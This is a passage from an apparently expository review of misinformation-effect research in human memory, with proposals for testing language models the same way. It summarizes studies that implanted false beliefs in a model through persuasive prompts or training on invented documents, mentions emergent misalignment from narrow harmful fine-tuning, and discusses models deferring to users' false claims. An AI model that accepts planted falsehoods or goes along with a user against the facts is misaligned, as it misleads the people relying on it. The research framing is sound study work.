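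Erasure comes last on all four measures, but this is weaker evidence against it than the estimate of *d* = 0.00 suggests. Matzke's analysis found that a wide range of values remained plausible for both *d* and *s*. The Bayes factor also treats every value of *d* from 0 to 1 as equally likely in advance. If misleading text erased only a few memories, the data would look nearly the same as under the no-conflict account, so this experiment could not have ruled that possibility out.

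The trees also leave out report bias in people who remember the light. After the correction, someone who had deferred to the questionnaire would name the colour, just as someone whose memory had been suppressed would, so *s* covers both cases. The chance-level second guesses in Loftus's 1979 work suggest that people rarely deferred in this way, but such deference may be the main cause of wrong answers in language models.

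The erasure tree also assumes that the colour disappears along with the light. If the stop sign replaced the light but left the memory of something green, people could still name the colour after the correction, and the result would look like suppression. A correct colour is therefore evidence that some of the memory survived, but the light itself may still have been lost.

### The same question for a model

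Researchers could run this experiment on a language model using only text. In a police report near the start of the context, the car approaches a green traffic light. Later, a user mentions the stop sign at that intersection. The researcher asks whether there was a traffic light or a stop sign, then tells the model that it was a traffic light and asks for the colour. In the control condition, the user mentions only the intersection.

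The test would be more sensitive than the original if the detail had many possible values, such as a four-digit number on the pole of the traffic light. With only three possible colours, guessing makes a third of lost memories look intact. If the researcher uses colour, it should vary between runs, because the stop sign may push guesses toward red. A model may also assume that a moving car had a green light, and running the test with the colour removed from the report would show how often it does.

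If the model gives the right detail, it could still access the original record when it answered the second question. The record was therefore not permanently lost, but the correct second answer doesn't show why the first was wrong. The user's message may have blocked access to the report until the correction, the model may have gone along with the user, or it may have treated the user as the better source.

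A transformer can also succeed easily, because the report is still intact in its context and the words "traffic light" in the correction lead it directly to the right sentence. In the human experiment, this would be like showing people the original picture again before asking about the colour.

Evidence from a related task suggests that one contradiction would do little harm. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models lists of entries such as "visual art: impressionism", in which later entries assigned new values to the same 46 categories. When asked for the first value in each category, the models averaged 93.9% correct with three values per category and 96.0% with fifty. Accuracy fell to 24.6% only at 300 values per category, or 13,800 entries, and the reasoning models o1 and o3 still scored 100% there. Since the lists got longer as contradictions accumulated,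 length may account for part of the decline.

Chattaraj and Raj suggest that in smaller models the new entries partly overwrite the old ones. In a transformer with causal attention, later entries can't change the stored activations of earlier ones, so competition when the model reads them back is a likelier cause. Old entries also remain active when the task is to recall the latest value. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, found that as updates piled up, models increasingly gave a value that a later entry had replaced. Chattaraj and Raj's models also had more trouble recalling the latest value than the first.

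A wrong second answer is therefore more surprising, and it is more informative if the model gets the detail right in the control condition. In an ordinary transformer, this pattern would mean the suggestion still interferes with retrieval after the correction, even though the record is intact. If the model also fails in the control condition, the text may be too long or the detail too obscure.

A correct answer is more informative if the question comes before the correction and names neither object, such as "What number was on the pole at the intersection?" A model that has just said "stop sign" but gives the number from the traffic light evidently had access to that part of the report all along. If it gives the number only after the correction, the correction may have restored access to the report or led the model to rely on information it could already access.

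### When the model can no longer reread the event

The test becomes harder, and closer to the human one, when the original text is gone, as it is for agents that continue from a summary. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, studied a similar case with simple problems. In one, someone buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, for a total of $46, but a false premise that the pens together cost $27 leads the model to answer $55. Kwon then replaced the conversation with a short note and told the model where the error was, without giving the right answer.

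Models could usually work out the correct total when the note kept the prices and quantities. When it kept only the wrong conclusion, even the strongest models failed, as did a small one with 8 billion parameters. Padding the note with neutral text didn't help, so the note's content mattered rather than its length. On a benchmark for customer-service agents, models recovered the right action 60% to 100% of the time from notes that kept the source information, but at most 14% of the time from notes without it.

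The prices play the same role as the colour of the light, since the wrong conclusion doesn't contain them. But in this example Kwon's template, not the false premise, removed the prices, so the experiment shows what happens after information is lost, not whether misinformation causes the loss. To test this, a researcher could let agents write their own notes after reading either the misleading message or the neutral one. If the misled agents leave out the number on the pole more often, the suggestion has led to a real loss of information, which anyone can confirm by reading the notes.

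In recurrent models, the loss can happen inside the network. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) explains that once their fixed-size state is full, new associations overwrite old ones with similar keys, and the model can no longer recover distant values exactly. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) notes that with the standard delta rule, this interference depends only on how much the keys overlap. If the type of sign and the number on the pole have very different keys, the number could survive after the traffic light is gone. Because the loss can be partial, a researcher should ask about several details before concluding that the model has kept or lost the event.

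### When the fact is in the weights

The Canberra example has no event to reread, and a correction would reveal the fact being tested. Once the researcher says that the capital is Canberra, the model can name the city's lake, which the user's claim about Sydney never put in doubt. The second question should therefore come before any correction and depend on which city is the capital without naming it. For example, the researcher could ask which body of water lies at the centre of Australia's capital. "Lake Burley Griffin" fits Canberra, and "Sydney Harbour" fits the false claim.

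Suppose the model names Sydney as the capital but then answers "Lake Burley Griffin". The false claim has changed the first answer but not the second, which looks like report bias. But the model may also have accepted the claim and failed to combine it with what it knows about Sydney. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes how models struggle to combine a false premise in the context with knowledge from their weights. To check, the researcher can say "Suppose Sydney were the capital" and ask the same question. If the model then answers "Sydney Harbour", it can apply the claim to the second question, so its earlier answer is better evidence that it had not accepted the claim.

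A wrong answer that fits neither city can also mislead, because a model may know a fact without being able to use it in a second step. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes one such failure to fine-tuning, which stores a new fact so that the model can state it but not reason from it. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens barely learned to follow a link to another person and then recall a birth year. Stronger models may do much better, but the test should include only consequences that the model gets right with the neutral prompt.

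If the model answers "Sydney Harbour", the claim has affected its answer about something that follows from the claim. This is more than a bias toward one named option, but it doesn't prove that the model believes the claim. *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) found that false statements in the context also lowered accuracy on related questions, though less so for more distantly related ones, and interpreted this as a change in the models' memory. However, the models' weights had not changed, and a model could have given the same answers by treating the statements as true without believing them.

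Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found this kind of playing along. They gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, through either persuasive system prompts or training on invented documents. Either way, the model applied most of the facts in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and in estimates several steps removed from the facts themselves. But when they told the model to scrutinize its beliefs, or had another model argue against the claim, the prompted model often dropped the false fact, while the trained one usually kept it. Consequence questions alone would have made the two look much more alike than they were. Telling a model to scrutinize its beliefs also puts pressure on it, though, so a model that then gives up a claim may be deferring again.

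In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) also used consequence questions, after placing a false claim in the model's own previous reply. A version of Llama fine-tuned to play historical figures reasoned from the claim 34.5% of the time, and more intensive character training raised this to 70.1%. The rate was 82% in a model with emergent misalignment, where training on narrow harmful examples makes a model behave badly much more widely, but that model was tested on a different set of claims. Truth probe scores for the false claims rose by 0.05, 0.12 and 0.28 respectively, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. The model with the largest rise usually reasoned as if the false claims were true, but its probe scores for them remained well below the average for true statements.

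## Asking where the information came from

Someone can remember that a traffic light was green and still be sure they saw a stop sign. To find out what misled people believe, researchers began asking them where they had come across the suggested item. People answer through source monitoring, the mental processes that trace an experience to its origin. *Source Monitoring*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of deciding whether you took your medication or only thought about taking it.

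Marcia Johnson and her colleagues theorized that people infer a memory's source from what the memory is like, because memories don't carry source labels. People who saw a hammer on a slide may remember its colour and its place in the toolbox. If they read about a screwdriver, they may instead remember the wording of the sentence. They can get the source wrong when two memories are alike or when they don't examine them closely.

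### More options than yes and no

In 1989, Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson showed people a picture of an office and then gave them a description to read. For the misled group, the description mentioned objects that were not in the picture. Some people then took a yes/no test on whether each object had been in the picture. Others took a source test, in which they said whether each object came from the picture, the text, both or neither. Misled people often said yes to the suggested objects on the yes/no test, but the source test showed no such effect.

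*Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* reports the same pattern in 128 older people, who wrote their own description of the scene before reading the misleading one. Those who took the yes/no test were suggestible, unlike those who took the source test.

Maria Zaragoza and John Koshmider, also in 1989, let people separate what they remembered seeing from what they only believed had been there. The false details did not make people more likely to claim that they remembered seeing them. A misled person who picks the screwdriver on an ordinary test may therefore know that it came from the text. That person isn't necessarily trying to please anyone. Ryan and Geiselman found in 1991 that some participants noticed the contradiction but accepted the text because they didn't think researchers would deliberately give them wrong information.

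The source test may change how people answer, so its results don't necessarily show what they believed all along. A yes/no question encourages people to say yes to anything familiar, including the suggested objects. A question about the source makes them try to recall the particular occasion, which takes more effort. Someone who says yes on a yes/no test may be sincere but careless, and might have corrected the mistake if asked about the source. Lindsay and Johnson's suggested objects were also additions to the scene that replaced nothing in it, so their experiment can't show whether people lose access to an original item.

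### What a warning can recover

Telling people that the text was wrong also takes away their reason to rely on it. In 1982, Greene, Flynn and Loftus told people that a narrative might contain mistakes because an inexperienced police cadet had written it. The warning helped if it came before the narrative but not if it came afterwards. Christiaansen and Ochalek suspected that this warning was too weak, because people might have taken it as an excuse for a few slips rather than a reason to search their memories. In their own study, they told people plainly, after the narrative, that it contained errors, and this late warning did bring back the original facts.

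Christiaansen and Ochalek also tested participants' memories before misleading them, which most earlier studies had not done. Participants saw 24 slides of a possible shoplifting and answered 31 questions about them. The main analysis used only the facts that each person had got right on this test, which removes most cases where there was no memory to recover. But the test may also have protected the memories, because people had just practised retrieving them.

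McCloskey and Zaragoza objected that scores after a warning cannot reveal how many people remember the original item. Someone who has no memory of the hammer but remembers reading about a screwdriver can now reject the screwdriver and pick the hammer by elimination. In the earlier example of 100 misled people, 40 remembered the hammer, 30 remembered only the text and 30 remembered neither. If all of them hear a convincing warning and then choose between hammer and screwdriver, the first two groups all answer correctly and half of the third guess right:

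40 + 30 + 15 = 85 correct

The score of 85 is 15 higher than in the control condition, where just as many people remembered the hammer. If the text had erased the hammer from the memories of 20 of the 40, and those 20 remembered the screwdriver and where they read about it, they would also choose the hammer by elimination, and the score would still be 85. Christiaansen and Ochalek's first test doesn't remove this problem, since a person can know a fact, forget it, and then work out the answer from the warning. A recall test is safer, because people can't work out which other tool was in the slides just by ruling out the screwdriver.

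### Lindsay's opposition test

In 1990, Lindsay published an experiment that combined recall with a much stricter warning. He took the idea from Larry Jacoby and his colleagues, who had people read a list of names and told them that none of the names was famous. Anyone who later remembered seeing a name on the list could therefore rule it out as famous. If people still called it famous, the name must have felt familiar without their remembering why. Psychologists call this the logic of opposition because the instruction and the feeling of familiarity push the answer in opposite directions.

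*Effects of Instructions and Delay of Recall on Memory* (Gamble, 1999) describes how Lindsay tested whether people confuse misleading suggestions with what they saw. People watched slides of an office theft and listened to a narrative with false details. Before the test, Lindsay told them that the narrative contained no correct answer to any of the questions. On the usual test, someone who wants to please the experimenter has a reason to repeat a false detail from the narrative, such as "screwdriver". After Lindsay's warning, both that wish and trust in the experimenter are reasons not to repeat it. A person who still does has most likely mistaken something they heard for something they saw.

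Lindsay also varied how easy it was to tell the two sources apart.

| | Hard to tell apart | Easy to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| When people heard the narrative | In the same session as the slides | Two days later, just before the test |
| Voice | The woman who had described the slides | A man |
| Setting | Seated in the same dark room | Standing beside their desks with the lights on |
| Time from slides to test | Two days | Two days |

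People in the hard condition reported the suggested details as part of the slides significantly more often than those in the easy condition, who rarely did so although they had heard the suggestions only minutes before. If people reported whichever detail was stronger in memory, those in the easy condition should have reported the suggestions more often, because their memory of them was fresher. The difference is good evidence that some people in the hard condition sincerely believed they had seen the suggested items.

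In both conditions, however, people recalled fewer of the original items when the narrative had contradicted them than when it had not. Even in the easy condition, where people could reject the screwdriver as something the man had said, they had more trouble recalling the hammer. Lindsay concluded that suggestions can impair people's ability to remember an event even when they are not confused about the source.

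That conclusion is plausible but less secure than the one about belief. A person may recall both a hammer and a screwdriver, be unsure which was in the slides, and leave the answer blank because one of them must be wrong. The experimenter would count this as a failure to recall the hammer. Such blanks should be rare in the easy condition, where people could usually tell the sources apart, but some may have been more cautious about reporting any item that conflicted with another. However, they were not especially cautious overall. Gamble reports that they gave more answers that had appeared in neither the slides nor the narrative, perhaps because they trusted that whatever came to mind was from the slides.

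Gamble raises another problem with comparing the two conditions. People who hear about coffee jars and magazines right after the slides may learn what sort of detail the experimenter cares about, while people who wait two days may spend that time going over the thief's appearance. In her own experiment, which contained no misinformation, a two-day delay reduced recall of the small objects but not of details central to the crime. This makes it risky to compare recall of the original details between Lindsay's groups. Comparing misled and control items within each group is less of a problem, since the same people heard about both at the same time.

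### People who say they both read it and saw it

In five experiments published in 1994, Zaragoza and Sean Lane found the sincere false memories that had been missing in 1989. They gave people a clear way to say that an item came only from the misleading material, but misled people still claimed to remember seeing some of the suggested items. These claims were more common when the suggestions came in questions about the event than when they came in a narrative. Zaragoza and Lane proposed that people reconstruct the scene to answer a question about it, and the suggested object becomes part of what they picture.

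*Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments* (Belli, Lindsay and colleagues, 1994) breaks down such answers in unusual detail. In the second experiment, 77 high school students saw the theft slides, read a misleading narrative and then learned that it contained false suggestions. For each object, they answered one question about what the slides had shown and another about what the narrative had said, leaving a line blank if they remembered nothing from that source.

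The students answered 154 such pairs of questions about objects the story had misled them about. They reported the suggested detail in 103 cases, and in 33 of these (32%) they said they had seen it in the slides. Guessing explains only part of this, because students gave the same details in 21% of their answers about the slides when the story had suggested them and in 6% when it had not.

In 28 of the 33 cases, the student also correctly reported that the detail had been in the story. These students remembered reading about the screwdriver and believed they had seen it too, so they had not swapped one source for the other. A test that allows only one source per detail would not detect this.

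In another 62 cases, the student gave the suggested detail for the story and left the line for the slides blank. If asked to choose between hammer and screwdriver, many of these students would probably have picked the screwdriver, and researchers could not have told them apart from the students who thought they had seen it. In only eight cases, a student reported both details and assigned each to the right source.

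Most of the students remembered few of the original details, even when they had not been misled. They recalled 16% after a neutral story and 10% after a misleading one. Many of the false memories must therefore have formed where the students had no memory of the original detail.

Loftus and Hoffman noted that a source error can occur with or without memory impairment, and they thought such cases worth studying for their own sake. Either way, Mike will describe the screwdriver to the police with conviction. Even if an intact memory of the hammer lies dormant, they wrote, researchers have to take the false report seriously. Their point is sound for testimony, because a court hears the report and has no access to the dormant memory. It doesn't settle the dispute about impairment, and Loftus and Hoffman didn't claim that it did.

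### Forbidding a model to use the passage

The opposition test is easy to adapt to language models. A researcher gives a model a passage that names Sydney as the capital of Australia, then says that whatever the passage states about the capital is false and that the model must not use it. The researcher then asks for the capital without listing any options, and counts each answer of "Sydney" as an intrusion.

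Some of these answers would have come up anyway, so the control condition needs the same instruction and a similar passage that makes no claim about the capital. The measure is then

intrusion effect = P(Sydney, misled) − P(Sydney, control)

where both probabilities come from runs with the instruction in place. A second control should mention Sydney equally often in a harmless role, such as the destination of a flight. If it produces as many intrusions as the false claim does, the word itself is drawing the model toward the answer, and the claim adds nothing.

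The passage must not mention Canberra. If it included a sentence such as "many people wrongly believe it is Canberra", a model told to reject the passage would have to work out that Canberra is in fact right. A model that avoided every city named in the passage would avoid the correct answer.

Answers other than Sydney are useful too. If the model names Canberra less often than in the control condition and names Melbourne or Perth instead, the passage may have made the right answer harder to retrieve. This would correspond to the lower recall in Lindsay's easy condition. Ruling out Sydney can't hide this effect, because it leaves every other city in the country as a possible answer.

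A list with only Canberra and Sydney would again be open to McCloskey and Zaragoza's objection. In the earlier example, Canberra scores 2 and Sydney 0 under the neutral prompt, so the model chooses Canberra 88% of the time. Suppose the passage raises Sydney's score by 3 and the instruction then lowers it by 5, to −2. The model now chooses Canberra 98% of the time. If the passage also lowers Canberra's score by 1, the model still chooses Canberra 95% of the time, so it does better than it did under the neutral prompt even though the passage has impaired it.

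The wording of the instruction matters for the same reason. "The passage is false" gives the model evidence against Sydney, while "Ignore the passage" only withdraws the evidence for it. A model that followed the second instruction perfectly would give the same answers as with the neutral prompt, so if it answered "Sydney" more often than that, the passage would still be influencing it. It makes sense to run both wordings, because the first is closer to Lindsay's test and the second has a clearer baseline.

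### Asking what the passage says and what is true

A researcher can also ask a model the two questions that Belli and colleagues asked their students: what does the passage give as the capital, and what is the capital? A person has to answer one before the other, and the first answer may influence the second. But the researcher can give a model exactly the same context twice and ask a different question each time.

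A model that answers "Sydney" and then "Canberra" has kept the claim separate from the fact. If it answers "Sydney" to both questions, it has either accepted the claim or only gone along with it, and we can't tell which from these answers. Experiments that vary who makes the claim or who will see the answer provide more direct evidence on this. A model might also answer "Canberra" to both, which would mean its own knowledge had distorted its account of the passage. The students made a similar mistake in five of the 154 cases, when they said the original detail had been in the story.

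These questions are worth asking twice, first without any warning and then with the opposition instruction. If the model says that the capital is Sydney but switches to Canberra once it learns that the passage is false, it could evidently still reach the right answer. But the switch doesn't show that its first answer was insincere. If Mike believed Maria and then heard that she had made the screwdriver up, he would go back to the hammer, and he would have been sincere both times. People in Lindsay's hard condition couldn't correct themselves this way because they didn't know which of their memories came from the narrative, but a model that can see where the claim came from doesn't have that problem.

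### Why following the instruction proves little

Lindsay's participants couldn't hear the narrative again, so they had to judge from memory whether the screwdriver came from the slides or the narrative. A transformer normally has the passage in its context when it answers, often with markers that show where a document or a user's message begins and ends. It can look up what the passage claims and avoid that answer. Success therefore shows that the model can find the claim and follow an instruction about it, but not what it would have represented as true without the instruction.

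Jacoby published a calculation in 1991 that helps to show how little a perfect score reveals. It compares two instructions, one to give the answer from the passage and one to avoid it. Let *R* be the probability that the model uses or avoids the passage as instructed, and *A* the probability that the claim determines the answer when this control fails. Then

P(Sydney, told to use it) = *R* + (1 − *R*) × *A*

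P(Sydney, told to avoid it) = (1 − *R*) × *A*

Subtracting the second from the first gives *R*. If the model says Sydney 98% of the time under the first instruction and 6% under the second, *R* is 0.92 and *A* is 0.06 / 0.08, or 0.75. The model rarely repeats the claim under the second instruction, but when control fails, it usually does. If the second figure were 1%, *A* would be only 0.33, so a handful of answers can change the estimate drastically. For a model that always obeys both instructions, *A* is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. The calculation also assumes that control and influence are independent, which is contested for people and untested here.

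The position of the instruction is also informative. An instruction before the passage can affect how the model processes every word of the claim, but one after it can affect only later computation. Greene and colleagues found that their weak warning helped people only when it came first. A model that shows more intrusions when the instruction comes late than when it comes early would have the same weakness. If the model can reason in writing, the researcher should also compare runs with and without that reasoning, since the model may avoid answering "Sydney" only because it first wrote that the passage is unreliable.

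A researcher could make the test harder by imitating Lindsay's two conditions. In the easy version, a police report and a false witness statement appear as separate documents, each labeled with its author's name. In the hard version, their sentences alternate in one style without labels, and the model is told to reject "what the witness said". The text would need enough clues for a careful reader to work out who said what, or no one could follow the instruction. Even then, the model can reread the whole text, so a mistake might mean only that it failed to sort the sentences.

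The test depends on what the model has kept only if the original text is no longer in its context. An agent could read both documents, write its own notes and continue from the notes alone. The researcher would then reveal that the witness was wrong. If the notes include "stop sign at the intersection" without a source, the agent can't know that the warning applies, and it will probably report the stop sign. This is close to human source confusion, and the researcher can see in the notes where the source was lost. For comparison, a second set of notes would contain the same facts with their sources attached.

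Training can also remove the text. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on invented documents, which left it with false facts in its weights and no passage to reread. An opposition instruction for this model would have to say that some of its training documents were false without naming the claim. To follow it, the model would have to identify which of its facts came from those documents.

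## Later tests that did find impaired memory

McCloskey and Zaragoza had found almost no lost memories when they asked people to choose between the original item and a novel one. In 1989, Robert Belli and, in a separate study, Barbara Tversky and Michael Tuchin asked about one item at a time. Both studies found that misled people recognized the original item less often.

### One item at a time

Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, suspected that people could pass the modified test without remembering the original item. Someone who saw a can of Coke and must choose between Coke and Sunkist can answer correctly just by knowing there was no Sunkist.

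Tversky and Tuchin showed 72 Stanford students the slides of the office theft and then gave them the written account. Each student's account named a wrong brand of soft drink or a wrong magazine and was vague about the other, so every student was misled about one item and served as a control for the other. The students then marked 32 statements true or false according to the slides. Six of these covered the three possible drinks and the three possible magazines. Tversky and Tuchin left out the tool used in the original experiments, partly because the scene implied that there was only one tool, whereas a cluttered office could easily hold several cans.

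| Students who said the item was in the slides | Control | Misled |
|---|---|---|
| Original item (for example Coke) | 65% | 43% |
| Suggested item (7-Up) | not applicable | 62% |
| Novel item (Sunkist) | 24% | 24% |

Misled students accepted the brand they had read about more often than the one they had seen, and 19% accepted both. Those who wrongly accepted the suggested item were more confident on average than those who correctly rejected it (3.6 versus 3.0 on a five-point scale).

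Tversky and Tuchin concluded that the suggestion interferes with access to the original memory. They compared this interference to older experiments in which people learned one response to a word and then another. The second response made the first harder to recall, but people could recall both on a more sensitive test. Tversky and Tuchin granted that the suggestion might have overwritten the original memory in some students.

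Belli asked each person about only one item from each category. In Loftus and Hoffman's version, a police officer asks Mike whether he saw a hammer or whether he saw a wrench, but not both. Belli's misled participants also said yes to the original item less often than the control group did. But they correctly rejected the novel item more often than the control group did, whereas Tversky and Tuchin found no difference.

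That difference is relevant to an objection Zaragoza and McCloskey had raised privately with Tversky and Tuchin in 1987. A student who never noticed the Coke but remembers reading about 7-Up may assume there was only one can and mark Coke false. In the control condition, the same student would have guessed, sometimes correctly. Reading about 7-Up therefore lowers the score for Coke even though nobody has forgotten it. In their published 1989 reply, Zaragoza and McCloskey maintained that there was still no evidence of impairment.

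Tversky and Tuchin doubted that many people reason this way in a long true/false test. Belli's design has the same problem, although they thought it avoided it by asking only one question per item. Anyone who remembers reading about 7-Up can reject Coke for that reason, even if the test never mentions 7-Up.

The responses to the novel item provide a better answer. A student who thinks "there was one can, and it was 7-Up" will reject Sunkist as well as Coke. This reasoning removes as many mistaken yeses to Sunkist as lucky yeses to Coke, so only a larger drop for Coke suggests an effect beyond this reasoning. Belli's participants did get better at rejecting novel items, which suggests that some reasoned this way. Belli concluded that participants' answers reflected both acceptance of the suggestion and interference with the original memory.

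The objection explains very little in Tversky and Tuchin's data. Suppose that students either remember the can or guess. If the 24% of the control group who accepted Sunkist were guessing, then about 24% accepted Coke by guessing too. Since 65% accepted Coke, about 41% remembered it. If misled students had lost no memories, about 41% of them would also have remembered Coke. Only 43% accepted it, so about 2% would have been guessing. About 2% should then have accepted Sunkist, but 24% did.

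The test can't exclude a different kind of report bias, in which students remembered the Coke but marked it false because they trusted the text more. About half of the students who remembered it would have had to do this to produce these numbers. That seems unlikely, because the instructions told them to answer from the slides and they were free to accept both brands.

### Sensitivity and criterion

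Psychologists usually analyse yes/no answers with signal detection theory. It assumes that every item feels familiar to some degree, and that a person says yes when the feeling exceeds some threshold. Sensitivity is the ability to tell old items from new ones, measured by how much more familiar the old ones feel. The criterion is the threshold, or how ready the person is to say yes. The usual measure of sensitivity is

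*d′* = *z*(yes rate for old items) − *z*(yes rate for new items)

where *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Tversky and Tuchin's rates give

control: *d′* = 0.385 − (−0.706) = 1.09

misled: *d′* = −0.176 − (−0.706) = 0.53

so the misled students were about half as good at telling Coke from Sunkist.

General caution does not explain why the students' yes rate for Coke fell from 65% to 43%. If the text had left their memories intact and only made them warier of saying yes to any brand, *d′* would have stayed at 1.09 and their yes rate for Sunkist would have fallen too, from 24% to 10%, or from about 17 students to 7. The Sunkist rate didn't change. Testing only Coke, the original item, could not have shown this, because a stricter criterion can lower that rate just as lost memory can.

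The calculation assumes that people apply the same threshold to Coke and to Sunkist. Belli and colleagues describe a case where they might not. Someone with a vague memory of a hammer may report it if nothing else comes to mind, but hold back if a wrench also comes to mind. The wrench doesn't make the hammer harder to remember in this case, but the team argued that a suggestion does more than change reporting if it changes how a memory feels.

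The sensitivity scores also conflict with results from the modified test. Under the same theory, the control group's *d′* of 1.09 should give 78% correct on a choice between Coke and Sunkist, and the misled group's *d′* of 0.53 should give 65%. With nearly the same slides, McCloskey and Zaragoza found 75% and 72%, so the prediction is close for the control group but 7 points too low for the misled group.

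Tversky and Tuchin's explanation, that misled people still know what they did not see, doesn't resolve this. The low yes rate for Sunkist is already part of *d′*. And rejecting Sunkist leads to the right choice only if Coke feels more familiar, which requires some memory of the Coke.

Belli and colleagues offer a more promising explanation. When the suggested item is an acceptable answer, people may think of it first, mistake it for something they saw and stop searching their memory. On the modified test, they notice that the suggested item isn't among the options, so they keep searching and often find the original. Reaction times support this. In experiments by Loftus, Donders, Hoffman and Schooler, misled people did as well as the control group on the modified test but took longer to choose. However, the explanation doesn't account for one result. People who think of 7-Up and stop searching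 should also reject Sunkist more often, but Tversky and Tuchin's students did not.

For a language model, a researcher would ask in separate runs whether the capital of Australia is Canberra, whether it is Sydney and whether it is Darwin, and each time record how far the score for "true" exceeds the score for "false". The gap between the results for Canberra and Darwin measures sensitivity, while an equal shift in both results is a change of criterion. A narrower gap after the misleading text would suggest impairment, provided the text doesn't argue against Canberra in particular.

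### Central details and delays of days

Later studies using the modified test also found impaired memory. Stephen Ceci, David Ross and Michael Toglia found it in preschool children in 1987. In 1992, Toglia and other colleagues found it in four-year-olds, and Belli, Windschitl, McCarthy and Winfrey found it in adults. All three teams made the critical objects conspicuous and waited three to seven days before the test. McCloskey and Zaragoza had used minor objects in a cluttered room and tested people within the hour.

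Maria Zaragoza's studies with children found no reliable loss after long delays. Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994), in *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect*, collected scores from studies on both sides of the debate. The table's last column estimates how many of the people who would have remembered the original lost access to it. The estimate assumes that anyone who doesn't remember the original is guessing, so a score of 80% means 60% remember and half of the other 40% guess right.

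| Long-delay comparisons | Control | Misled | Estimated loss among those who would have remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceci, Ross and Toglia (1987) | 87% | 71% | 43% |
| | 88% | 72% | 42% |
| Belli, Windschitl and others (1992) | 75% | 67% | 32% |
| | 80% | 70% | 33% |
| Toglia and others (1992) | 80% | 68% | 40% |
| | 77% | 60% | 63% |
| | 80% | 62% | 60% |
| Zaragoza (1991) | 73% | 69% | 17% |
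| Zaragoza, Dahlgren and Muench (1992) | 86% | 83% | 8% |
| | 77% | 80% | none |

The same estimate for McCloskey and Zaragoza's six experiments is 12%. A loss of a third or more is much larger, and report bias toward the suggested item can't explain it on this test.

It is less clear that the delay caused the impairment. Belli, Windschitl and their colleagues also tested adults after a short delay and found no loss, with the misled group scoring 85% and the control group 80%. But they had shown each slide for 0.3 seconds in the short-delay version and five seconds in the long-delay version, to keep short-delay scores below the ceiling and long-delay scores above chance. People may therefore have stored quite different memories in the two versions. Carla Chandler's experiments, which used very different pictures, had the opposite pattern. Most of her short-delay comparisons showed losses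 of 5 to 11 points, but in her four long-delay comparisons the scores were within 2 points of each other.

A delay could matter because the suggestion usually comes close to the test. After a week, the suggestion is more recent than the original memory, so it may come to mind first and block that memory. The suggestion might also damage a memory that has had time to fade. Belli tested the blocking idea in 1993 and found no support for it. A year later, Belli and colleagues could still only speculate about the cause of the impairment.

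### Forty-four comparisons together

Payne and colleagues found 48 comparisons with the modified test in 13 articles and book chapters. They excluded four in which both groups scored above 94%, because scores that high left no room for a difference to show. Only 14 of the remaining 44 had a statistically significant effect, so a simple count of the results would have favored McCloskey and Zaragoza's position.

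On average, however, accuracy was lower in the misled condition (71.7%) than in the control condition (75.8%), a difference of 4.1 points that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 40 comparisons without a tie, 30 showed lower accuracy after misleading information. Many of the individual experiments were too small to detect an effect of this size, as Loftus and her colleagues had argued in 1985.

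The drop in scores varied widely, so the overall average of 4 points represents few kinds of experiment well. The listed scores give a mean drop of 7.4 points for long delays and 2.6 points for short ones. But half of the 14 long-delay comparisons, those from Ceci's, Toglia's and Belli's teams, average 13.9 points, and the other half average only 1.0. Without Chandler's experiments, the short-delay average is 1.3.

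Payne and colleagues also found larger effects where people remembered more to begin with. The correlation between control accuracy and the size of the effect was 0.54, and control accuracy averaged 81.1% in the comparisons with a significant effect and 73.6% in the others. This makes sense, because misleading text can only impair memory in people who remember the original. If it makes one in six of those people forget, accuracy falls from 85% to about 79% in an easy experiment, but only from 65% to 62.5% in a hard one.

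Part of that correlation is probably an artefact. The effect is control accuracy minus misled accuracy, so a control group that does well by chance raises both control accuracy and the effect. Payne and colleagues replied that chance alone would produce as many large reversed effects as large ordinary ones, and the data contained very few reversals. They thought it implausible that about 14 significant reversals had gone unpublished. This is a good argument that the average effect is real, but it doesn't show how much of the correlation is real, because chance variation in the control scores adds to the correlation even if the average effect is real.

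The correlation may also explain why delay seemed to matter. Control groups did better on average after long delays than after short ones, because researchers who planned to wait a week made their materials easier to remember. Long delays therefore tended to coincide with good memory for the original, and the meta-analysis can't separate their effects.

### Recall after twelve minutes

Belli and colleagues tested whether impairment could occur with minor details and short delays. Their experiments used recall and, unlike the 1987 recall study, accepted the suggested item as an answer. In the first experiment, 72 students learned that the account had been partly wrong. They then wrote down whatever they remembered about each object, from either source, with room for two answers. They recalled the original in 47% of control cases and 37% of misled cases.

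Guessing accounted for some of this 10-point difference, possibly about half. The team gave the same test to 36 people whose slides had none of the critical objects. Their guesses would have scored 7.8% in the control condition and 2.8% in the misled condition, presumably because people who can write down the suggested brand have less reason to guess another.

A third experiment, with 288 students, measured guessing directly. Each student saw some slides with the critical objects and others without them, which gave a guessing rate for every condition. The students recalled about 36% of the original details they had seen in the control conditions and about a quarter in the misled condition, while the guessing rates did not differ reliably. The experiment also tested whether the usual control text, which mentions "a tool", helps people by reminding them of the hammer. It did not, since students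 did equally well when the text left out the tool.

The main comparison in that experiment was only marginally significant across students, so the team ran a fourth experiment in which the misled and control objects were about equally easy to recall. The 40 students who saw the objects recalled 43% of the control details and 27% of the misled ones. As before, the 24 students who had not seen the objects showed no difference in guessing.

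These results are hard to attribute to deference, because the students knew that the account contained errors, were allowed to give both answers and were encouraged to write down even faint memories. The results may instead show a mild form of impairment, in which the suggestion comes to mind first and people stop searching their memory. A further prompt might have been enough to help them remember the hammer. This would also explain why the 1987 recall study found no loss, since its questions ruled out the suggested item and gave people a reason to keep searching.

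### When people notice the contradiction

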